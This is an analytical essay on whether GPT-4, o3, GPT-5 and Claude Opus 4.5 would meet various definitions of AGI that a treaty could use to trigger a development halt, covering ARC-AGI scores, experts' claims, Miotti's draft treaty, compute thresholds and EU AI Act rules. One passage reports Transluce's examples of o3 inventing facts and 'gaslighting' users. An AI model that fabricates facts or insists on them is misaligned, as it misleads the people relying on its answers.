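ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits them into matching holes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people took about 300 seconds on average per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for the original set. ARC Prize tested about 400 members of the public, who on average solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people. Occupation and experience with mathematics or programming made no clear difference. o3 scored about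 3%, and ARC Prize generally treats scores below 5% as noise.

This is good evidence that o3 lacked an ability that ordinary people have. It is weaker evidence of how far o3 was from human ability overall, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and AI models are likely to score low at first on a new version of the test.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen since. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reports that the winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition reached 24.03%. Competition entries must run on limited computing resources, so this figure is a minimum for what AI could do on the test by then. ARC Prize has moved on to a third version of the test, which is interactive.

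Fortune (2024) reported that the preview's scores immediately led some people to ask whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Chollet said it had not, because o3 still failed some very easy tasks and he had never regarded success on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI, who also thought people were reading too much into the scores.

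Frazier and colleagues thought it largely irrelevant whether o3 was "true AGI". They argued that o3 could already handle new situations and solve complex problems, and so raised the practical concerns behind the debate about AGI. A government that wanted to interpret a halt trigger by its purpose could use the same argument. However, Frazier and colleagues relied heavily on the o3 preview's score, and their case would have been weaker for the model released to the public four months later.

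### Cowen's post and Marcus's reply

Cowen dismissed benchmarks. On 16 April 2025 he wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously," in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He invited readers to ask o3 many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He suggested that AGI might be like pornography, in that he knew it when he saw it. The phrase comes from Potter Stewart, a United States Supreme Court justice who declined to define hard-core pornography in a 1964 case.

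His question about expectations is more useful than the joke. Answering it means applying the standard one held before the model appeared, which guards against raising the standard each time a model meets it. But few people had written their expectations down, and those who had did not agree.

In a follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), Cowen claimed that o3 beats humans "pretty much across the board". He gave three examples of questions it answered well:

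- why the novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying
- why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones
- how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee

Cowen thought even human experts would struggle to match o3's answers, and he had discussed Burliuk with a central figure in that market. He conceded that o3 made mistakes and that some questions, typically ones humans find simple, could trick it. He also didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI.

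Cowen's examples cover very different subjects, but in all of them the task is to answer a written question in a few paragraphs. Answering such questions well takes wide reading and fluent writing, at which language models are strongest. The questions have no agreed answers, and Cowen judged the replies himself, knowing they came from o3. His evidence supports the claim that o3 was an exceptionally well-read adviser, but it provides little support for "across the board", which would have to include work that takes days and tasks whose results someone can check.

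Marcus replied the next day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, accusing Cowen of lowering the bar for AGI to whatever he chose, without discussing any published definition. The classic definition, as Marcus summarizes it, is that an AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can do. He also objected that Cowen never explained why o3 met the standard when earlier models had not. That objection is sound, because anyone who claims that AGI arrived on a particular day needs to identify what changed.

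Marcus supported his case with two sets of early tests. Colin Fraser, a sceptic of language models, found that o3 added whole numbers correctly only about 87% of the time. Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, published many examples of what Marcus calls hallucination and gaslighting. The errors in addition would matter little under a clause that counts a system's tools as part of the system, since o3 can do sums in Python. Transluce's findings are more damaging, because doing sums in Python does not stop a model from inventing facts.

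### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a position between the two. Willison (2025) quoted the central passage of his post on 20 April. Mollick wrote that he did not really know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, because AGI is hard to define, but that people could credibly see them as "Jagged AGI". By this he meant systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable elsewhere that it often takes a human expert to find out where they can be trusted. *Ist ChatGPT o3 schon klüger als wir alle?* (asator) reproduces a longer extract about a brainteaser that the AI often got wrong. Mollick did not think this cancelled out its success on much harder ones.

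Marcus cited Mollick as acknowledging that o3 was not really AGI, or was "jagged" AGI at best. Mollick's own wording is less definite, and it leaves open whether a jagged AGI is a kind of AGI. If a treaty clause averaged performance across fields, o3's best fields could have made up for its failures. If it required human-level performance in each field, Mollick's description would itself be evidence that o3 fell short.

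### Statements by OpenAI's staff

Vahid Kazemi, who worked at OpenAI, claimed in December 2024 that the company had already achieved AGI. Noor Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that he posted this on X a few days after the full release of o1, the reasoning model that preceded o3. He claimed that the models were "better than most humans at most tasks", not that they were better than any human at any task. The blog post *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) also quotes his response to people who think that language models merely follow recipes. Kazemi replied that the scientific method is itself a recipe: observe, hypothesize and verify.

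Kazemi's standard is clearer than Cowen's because it specifies a group of humans and a share of tasks. But he did not list the tasks. His claim about o1 is plausible if they are all exam questions, and much less plausible if they also include ordinary work such as running a shop, looking after a patient or keeping a project going for a month.

Altman initially denied that OpenAI had built AGI. On 20 January 2025, a month after the o3 preview, he complained on X about hype and told people to lower their expectations, as American Bazaar reported. By December he had changed his position. In an interview published on 18 December, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said that nobody had properly defined AGI and that it had gone "whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims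 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes his words "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He proposed that people accept this and define superintelligence instead. He suggested defining it as a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a large laboratory than any person could, even a person with AI's help.

This is the most senior statement from any laboratory before the cut-off, but Altman was proposing what to call existing systems, not reporting a finding about one of them. He named no test, and he described the period as "fuzzy", with more and more people believing that AGI had arrived. According to The AI Corner's summary of the interview, *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, the models still lacked continuous learning, which Bubeck had required of "uppercase" AGI in 2023. The remark had no legal consequences. Under a halt trigger, it could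 have stopped his company's main research, so he would presumably have worded it more carefully.

Both Altman and Cowen thought that AGI had arrived without much effect. Cowen expected no significant movement in stock and bond prices because he believed investors had already allowed for rapid progress. Opponents of a halt could use this to argue for a narrow purposive reading. They could say that if AGI had arrived and even those who said so saw no emergency, the drafters must have meant something more powerful. In *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, suggested that society may already have crossed the threshold, but his suggestion and OpenAI's claims about Astra came too late for the retroactive test.

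### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, makes the fullest argument that existing models qualify as AGI. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. The article is a comment, meaning that it argues for a view rather than reporting new experiments.

The argument that these models are AGI uses a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. The system needs both breadth, meaning ability in domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. According to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, it need not be perfect, master every field,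 work like a human brain or surpass humans. No individual person is perfect or masters everything, and the argument's proponents consider it unfair to ask more of a machine.

Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three grades:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
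- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that leading language models have reached the first two grades, and that the superhuman grade is unnecessary because hardly any human reaches it. They compare this with how we infer a colleague's intelligence from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside the colleague's head and often from weaker evidence than the models now provide. They also admit that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", according to the excerpts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. This is as much a problem for a halt trigger as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's scorecard.

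The claim concerns leading language models as a class. Johnson names one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which people judged to be human 73% of the time in a Turing test that other researchers at the university reported in March 2025. The olympiad results also date from 2025. The main evidence for both grades therefore existed before the cut-off, and a treaty body could have made the same argument in December 2025, although Chen and colleagues published their comment later.

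The body would also have had to find a single system that met the whole standard. The systems that reached gold-medal standard were reasoning models, but GPT-4.5 was not. Conversational ability in one model and mathematical ability in another would not show that either was generally intelligent, so the body would have had to test o3, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 on everything in the expert grade.

### Objections and replies

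Chen and colleagues answer a long list of objections, and philosophers who commented on Daily Nous disputed several of the answers. Their comments were quick reactions to a short article, and not all were hostile. Martin Peterson found the argument fairly convincing. A treaty drafter can use the exchange to see which requirements they would have to include in a definition of AGI or leave out.

One objection is that language models have no goals of their own and act only when a user asks them to. Chen and colleagues accept this description but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could count as intelligent even though it only answered questions. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them, which the comparison doesn't address. The two sides disagree about a definition, so experiments can't settle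 the question, but a treaty could by including or omitting a requirement of autonomy.

Another objection is that the models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story pointed out that this reply is inconsistent with their definition, which refers to what humans can do. Some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, so in his view they cannot dismiss those tasks as a human-centred bias. He is right about the wording, although "almost all" in the definition leaves some room for exceptions. A treaty drafter could avoid the dispute by writing "tasks that a person can do at a computer".

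Chen and colleagues compare models' false statements to humans' false memories, which people often assert confidently. Elisa Freschi replied that AI makes quite different mistakes from humans. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can usually tell which of her answers are likely to be wrong, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. The comparison with humans doesn't answer this objection, which is about whether anyone can know when to trust an answer, not how many answers are wrong. Mollick calls the models jagged for a similar reason.

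Chen and colleagues also respond to the objection that models need large amounts of data. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. That is a fair answer if a trigger concerns what a system can do now, but it would fail under the approach of Chollet, who treats the efficient learning of new skills as the essence of intelligence.

Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Chen and colleagues consider it biased to demand more proof from machines than from people, but Maudlin replied that it is reasonable to consider how a system produces its answers. He compared this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

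Maudlin's argument, like Gopnik's doubts about whether GPT-4 reasoned, matters less to a trigger that requires only performance. But a practical version of it still applies. Bubeck's warning about GPT-4 and Amazon's interview questions also holds for olympiad medals, which are weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. A fair test of whether a model can do "almost all" cognitive tasks would therefore have to include ordinary tasks as well.

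Kenny Easwaran questioned the assumption that humans have general intelligence at all, but this would not matter to a treaty that used human ability as its threshold. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". If the parties to a treaty had given AGI a special meaning, evidence that a model is generally intelligent in the everyday sense would not be enough to meet the treaty's condition.

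### Property, bar and evidence

Chollet used his standard to deny that o3 was AGI, but the table includes it because it is the most demanding standard that anyone applied to the model at the time.

| Position | Property | Bar | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, December 2024 | The ability to handle new tasks | Nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for AI | Very easy puzzles that the o3 preview failed |
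| Kazemi, December 2024 | Performance across tasks, with no list of them | Better than most humans at most tasks | His own opinion of OpenAI's models, including o1 |
| Cowen, April 2025 | Good answers to questions on many subjects | As smart as the user had expected AGI to be | His own questions, which he judged himself |
| Mollick, April 2025 | General capabilities, including on tasks without specific training | Superhuman in enough areas to change work and life; unreliability allowed | His own trials of o3 and Gemini 2.5 |
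| Altman, December 2025 | None named | None named | None named |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Breadth and depth of cognitive ability | Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | Turing tests, olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, from several models |

Chollet's standard would be the easiest to apply to o3, because a single suitable task is enough to show that a system falls short, and ARC-AGI-2 contained many. Using it to establish that a system is AGI would be much harder, because a treaty body could not be certain that no such task existed, however long it searched. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt would also have a strong incentive to keep looking for one.

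## Wordings that ask for human-level performance on a wide range of tasks

Miotti's draft treaty of November 2023 provides a legal definition of AGI, whereas the people who called GPT-4 or o3 an AGI were not applying one. Article I(4) defines AGI as AI that achieves "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and is not "constrained to a narrow or specific domain of expertise". Article II(4) requires every party to prohibit its development and use for both civilian and military purposes. Read literally, this wording would probably have covered GPT-4 in 2023.

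The draft has no panel of experts and no waiting period. The ban applies to any system that meets the definition, and each government must work out for itself which systems do. Governments that disagree must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. In the retroactive test, this trigger therefore fires if a government applying the definition faithfully would have had to prohibit the system.

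### The definition, phrase by phrase

The draft gives six descriptions of "artificial intelligence". One covers any artificial system that solves tasks requiring human-like cognition or communication, which fits a chatbot well enough. It refers to systems rather than models, so tools supplied by the developer probably count as part of the system, such as the Python that o3 can use for arithmetic.

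The system must also "achieve" human-level performance, so coming close is not enough. The Microsoft researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 was "strikingly close" to human level would not by itself show that it met the definition. But they were judging GPT-4's performance as a whole, while the definition concerns particular tasks. GPT-4 matched or beat people at some of these, such as the mock coding interviews. "Performance" ordinarily means what someone usually manages, not their best attempt, so a government should give the interview scores more weight than the single success with the stacked eggs.

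"Human-level" is the hardest phrase to interpret, because the draft doesn't specify which humans. For example, most adults cannot translate from Portuguese at all, so if the standard is a typical adult, any system that produces a rough translation passes. If the standard is the people who normally do the task, the system has to match a working translator. If it is the best humans, the system has to reach a level that very few translators reach.

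The middle reading seems closest to ordinary usage. People who say that a program translates at human level are normally comparing it with translators, but if they say the same about writing polite letters, they are comparing it with more or less everyone. The draft's definition of superintelligence, as AI that exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains, also counts against the lowest reading. If "human-level" meant the level of a typical adult, a system slightly better than that in most subjects would already be a superintelligence.

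"A wide variety" means that the tasks must differ from each other, but it doesn't specify what share of all tasks a system must master. Miotti's wording therefore requires much less than Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires almost all cognitive tasks. If GPT-4 writes, translates and programs at human level, its poor tic-tac-toe doesn't count against it under Miotti's wording. The failures that Marcus and Davis collected would matter only if the remaining tasks were no longer a wide variety. A system with uneven abilities therefore does far better under this definition than under a clause that requires human-level performance in each field. The word "intellectual" also excludes driving, cooking and most other physical work.

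The last phrase, about narrow domains, excludes a chess program and perhaps a system that does many tasks but only in mathematics. Language models meet this requirement more easily than any other part of the definition.

The definition does not require memory, autonomy, understanding or the ability to learn from experience, all of which people have demanded of an AGI. The gaps that kept GPT-4 from being "uppercase" AGI in Bubeck's view would therefore have mattered only if they lowered its performance on the tasks in question.

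### GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 on a literal reading

By the end of 2023, a government could have listed a variety of tasks that GPT-4 did about as well as the people who normally do them. The list would have included explaining, summarizing, translating, writing letters and answering interview questions for programmers. Much of the published evidence came from Microsoft and was about a version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not use. However, the draft doesn't restrict what evidence counts, so a government that distrusted Microsoft could have tested the public version and a few hundred people on the same written tasks.

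Matuschak (2023) used the term in much this way in *GPT-4*, a page of personal notes, where he called the model a "(weak, amnesiac) AGI" that could match or exceed a typical well-educated teenager on basically any short-lived intellectual task. He relied on a paper rather than his own tests, so his note is evidence of how people used the term, not of what GPT-4 could do. Weakness, amnesia and a limit to short tasks are serious defects, but none of them excludes a system from Miotti's definition.

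The trigger applies to GPT-4 unless "human-level" means the level of the best experts. A government that wanted to keep GPT-4 legal would have disputed the list item by item. It could fairly have argued that GPT-4 did not do legal research at human level, because it invented court cases, and a human researcher who did that would soon be fired. It could have raised similar objections about writing biographies, arithmetic without tools, and any project that requires remembering last week's work. The remaining tasks are still different enough to count as a wide variety in ordinary English.

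OpenAI had a working version of GPT-4 by September 2022, before the treaty's assumed start, so the ban on development could have covered only later work on the model. The ban on use would still have applied in full, making the public release in March 2023 illegal. OpenAI could apparently have kept the model on its computers, since Article II(4) does not mention possession.

It is easier to argue that o3 meets the definition than that GPT-4 does, because o3's reasoning and tools removed some of GPT-4's weaknesses. o3 did very badly on ARC-AGI-2, but the definition does not require every ability. Its tendency to make up facts would still disqualify it from some tasks.

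The definition has no upper limit, so a later model falls outside it only if it has lost abilities that its predecessors had. Nobody has argued that GPT-5 lost any. The same reasoning applies to Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model released more than two and a half years after GPT-4.

### The argument from the draft's purpose

Miotti published his draft eight months after GPT-4's release and almost certainly knew of the model, but in the preamble he treated human-level AI as something nobody had yet created. He wrote that its creation "should only occur once" the international community is confident that it can control the technology, and that the parties wish to prevent efforts to develop it prematurely. Under Article VI, a future agency may lift the moratorium when it has compelling evidence that it can safely build human-level AI. Miotti would not have written this if he had thought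 that GPT-4, which millions of people were already using, was human-level AI.

Two further passages support this reading. Article II(4) bans AGI together with "other forms of highly dangerous" AI. The word "other" implies that AGI is highly dangerous, so a government could argue that a chatbot that poses no great danger is not AGI, however well it does on exams. In his introduction, Miotti also wrote that a few companies were trying to create extremely powerful systems that could outperform human reasoning, and he gave AGI as one name for them. That is a higher standard than Article I(4) sets. The introduction is not part of the treaty, but it could serve as supplementary evidence because "human-level" is ambiguous.

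This is a convincing account of what Miotti meant, and he probably did not regard GPT-4 as AGI. But it is much weaker in the retroactive test, which assumes that the treaty had been in force since January 2023. Parties who signed before GPT-4's release would naturally have described AGI as a future technology, so their preamble would not show whether GPT-4 was what they meant by AGI. At most it would show that they did not consider ChatGPT, then about a month old, to be AGI. GPT-4 was clearly better than that version of ChatGPT, but the text again leaves open how much better it had to be.

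The same preamble also supports an early halt, because it requires a confidence in human control that no government could claim in 2023. A government also could not easily argue that banning a chatbot would be "manifestly absurd", because the draft's limit on training compute would have banned GPT-4 anyway. Miotti may have included both rules because he saw GPT-4 as uncomfortably close to AGI but not as AGI itself. But parties that had accepted the limit could not then claim they had never contemplated outlawing GPT-4.

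The literal reading is somewhat stronger for GPT-4 under the test's terms, although a court that treated the text as a product of November 2023 might well decide the other way. For o3 and GPT-5, the literal reading is considerably stronger. Miotti's knowledge of GPT-4 is not evidence about systems that appeared in 2025, and an opponent of the halt would have to argue that those systems were not dangerous enough.

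### The limit on training compute

Article II(1) of Miotti's draft prohibits developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit. This is an outside estimate, but GPT-4 would still exceed the limit unless the estimate were at least twenty times too high. The clause therefore covers GPT-4 without anyone having to decide whether it is intelligent.

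Estimates for later models are rougher but lead to the same result. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, a predecessor of Opus 4.5, "speculative". Even the lowest of these numbers is eleven times the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and more than 30 have now reached that scale. It is very unlikely that o3, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 used less than a tenth of that amount.

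The clause has a loophole. The draft defines FLOP as single-precision operations, which use 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large language models mostly with 16-bit or shorter numbers. Read literally, the clause doesn't count those operations, so GPT-4 might fall below the limit. If two 16-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, GPT-4 would still exceed the limit tenfold. An interpreter would almost certainly reject the loophole because it would defeat the point of the clause. A drafter could also close it with one sentence, which would be much easier than removing the ambiguity of "human-level".

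A compute limit can also take effect before a model is finished. A developer has to plan a large training run and reserve the computers for it, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the run will use. The draft requires governments to be able to stop a run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold. By contrast, nobody could have established that GPT-4 performed at human level before GPT-4 existed.

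The compute clause is weak because it doesn't measure the capabilities the treaty is meant to restrict. It would ban any model above the limit, even one that only forecasts the weather, but it wouldn't cover an AGI trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Miotti acknowledged that the thresholds were imperfect proxies and that dangerous systems would need less compute over time, so the draft requires a review of the threshold at least once a year. In the meantime, the AGI clause covers capable systems below the limit.

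| System | AGI clause, literal reading | AGI clause, purposive reading | Compute clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Fires, unless "human-level" means the best experts | Cannot be decided from the text; does not fire if the drafter knew of GPT-4 | Fires |
| o3 | Fires, with the same exception | Cannot be decided from the text | Almost certainly fires |
| GPT-5 | Fires, with the same exception | Cannot be decided from the text | Almost certainly fires |
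| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fires, with the same exception | Cannot be decided from the text | Almost certainly fires |

### The generality test in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already contains a test of generality. Point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and is suitable for integration into a variety of other products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed another definition in the same article and added two, but did not change this one.

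The range of tasks is close to Miotti's "wide variety", but a model has to perform them "competently", the word Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used in their essay. The definition does not compare models with humans. It also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exception would be a serious defect in a halt trigger, because the halt could not begin until the model was on the market.

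The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets the definition. The Commission noted that the definition contains no specific criteria for developers to check, and considered it infeasible to list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general. It therefore adopted an indicative criterion, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

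The number comes indirectly from the Act's preamble, which gives a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as a sign of significant generality. Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. For many language models, one can estimate the compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, the fragments of text in the training data. The guidelines give two examples that show how rough a proxy this is:

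- A model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens used 6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the line.
- A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below it, although the model is more than six times as large.

Compute alone would not separate general models from narrow ones. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, the first two models above 10^23 FLOP were DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, which could only play Go. The second part of the criterion excludes such systems. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and considers that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

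Meeting both parts creates only a presumption that a model is general-purpose. A model that exceeds 10^23 FLOP and generates text is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. In exceptional cases, a model below that threshold is general-purpose because it displays significant generality. Someone therefore still has to judge how general the model is in a disputed case. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

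The Commission also considered using test results. *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*, by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, reports the draft guidelines' view that benchmarks were "too immature" to classify these models reliably. In the final text, the Commission left open the possibility of taking them into account later.

The draft guidelines had also proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, as the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The Commission explained that the smaller models among its original examples were research projects by non-commercial groups, which it thought unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. It therefore raised the threshold tenfold within a few months, without any change to the text of the law. The increase was sensible, but a body with the same freedom under a halt treaty could ban or exempt a system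 without amending the treaty.

### Duties instead of a halt

All four systems in the retroactive test would meet the European definition, as would a very large number of weaker models. GPT-4 used about 200 times the indicative amount of compute and clearly performs a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI counts 45 large-scale models from the European Union and 41 from the United Kingdom, and more than half of the known total comes from the United States.

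The Act can include so many models because the consequences are mild. A developer that wrongly classifies a narrow model as general-purpose does some unnecessary paperwork. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

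The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers must also test for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Even this group is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 24 such models at the end of 2024 and forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306.

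The standard behind that presumption is relative. Under the Act, a model meets it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. A relative standard works for duties that should always apply to the most advanced models, but it would make no sense as a trigger for a halt. Some model is always the most advanced, so the trigger would have been met on the first day.

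European legislators accepted a low and vague bar for generality in a law that lets developers continue, which is weak evidence that governments would accept a similar bar in a treaty that makes developers stop. If the European definition had triggered a halt from January 2023, it would have banned both GPT-4 and a model with 600 million parameters. Governments that foresaw this would have refused to sign, demanded a higher bar, or signed and then argued for a narrow reading.

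One solution is to have a low threshold trigger closer supervision rather than a ban. The Existential Risk Observatory, which published Scholefield and colleagues' review, proposes a treaty in which models above a compute threshold come under strict oversight, and development stops only if safety institutes find the risks unacceptable. Miotti's draft also treats compute in stages, with regulation from 10^21 FLOP and prohibition from 10^24. But it has no intermediate stage for generality. A system that had no special treatment is banned completely once it performs a wide variety of tasks at human level, and the draft does not specify which humans it means.

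## Wordings that set a measured score

Miotti's definition is hard to apply mainly because "human-level" could refer to almost any group of humans. A drafter could replace the phrase with a test and a pass mark. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57% on the most detailed test so far, so a treaty that used it would clearly distinguish the two models. Governments would still have to agree on the pass mark, and on whether a high score in one ability can make up for a zero in another.

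### The standard of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities at least match those of a well-educated adult in breadth and strength. Its co-authors include Marcus, who had rejected the claims about the chatbots of 2023 and about o3.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the definition into a test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person now follow it to some extent. The researchers chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score, to reward breadth. A score of 100% means AGI.

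Within each ability, a system earns points for narrower skills. Three examples show how high the pass marks are:

- **Science (2 points):** the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for university credit. The top grade in one subject earns one point.
- **Common sense (2 points):** more than 85% on a benchmark about everyday physics and more than 80% on one about everyday morality, without a search engine and with no partial credit.
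- **Writing (3 points):** at least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school.

The top Advanced Placement grade often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a university degree implies. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, so a treaty that required "the level of a well-educated adult" would set a lower threshold than one that required 100%.

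The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can choose the best tests available and mark a system by hand. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two examiners can reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. A treaty would need to appoint an examiner, since a one-point difference could decide whether a system is legal.

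### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models, with GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (keeping information in mind while using it) | 2 | 4 |
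| Long-term memory storage (retaining new information) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling knowledge quickly and accurately) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, including vision and hearing, which the tested version did not have. GPT-5 scored zero on only one, storing new memories. People use this ability every day, for example to recall yesterday's conversation with a colleague. Bubeck had noticed the same gap in 2023. Both models also got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which count toward memory retrieval.

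A model can score zero on an ability and still sometimes succeed at it. GPT-4 got no points for theory of mind, although it had correctly answered the Microsoft researchers' question about the cat and the basket. It got full marks for arithmetic, although Bubeck had seen it make mistakes in simple addition. Both results make sense if a system earns points only for reaching a certain standard, since one good answer isn't enough to reach it and a few errors don't necessarily prevent it.

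Developers can also hide a weakness by using a strength to compensate for it. For example, a model without long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations each time, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them poor substitutes, because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on work that takes weeks. If a treaty counted a developer's tools as part of the system, a chatbot with a good search engine might score higher than it would under their approach.

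### What a single zero does to the score

The total is an arithmetic mean. If each ability has a score out of 100, GPT-5's total is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57.

The zero lowers GPT-5's total by at most ten points, and its perfect mathematics score makes up for all of them. Fourati (2025) objects to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, arguing that abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that a system completely lacking an essential ability is not general, however high its average.

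A geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces the result to zero. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore have a geometric mean of zero. But the result changes abruptly as soon as the missing ability appears at all. This is what would happen to GPT-5 if only its score for memory storage changed:

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
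|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |
| 100% | 67% | 61% |

Raising a score from 0% to 1%, which no user would notice, adds 39 points to the geometric mean, while raising one from 30% to 100%, which would transform the product, adds only seven. A treaty body that used this mean would have to be very sure that any score of zero was correct.

Fourati replaces scores of zero with one millionth of full marks and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. That figure depends on the replacement value. With one thousandth, the same GPT-5 results would give a geometric mean of about 31%.

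### The coherence-based measure

Fourati doesn't propose to use the geometric mean alone. He treats it as one member of a family of means, which differ in how far strengths can offset weaknesses. For ten scores s1 to s10 and a number p, the mean is

M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + ... + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p).

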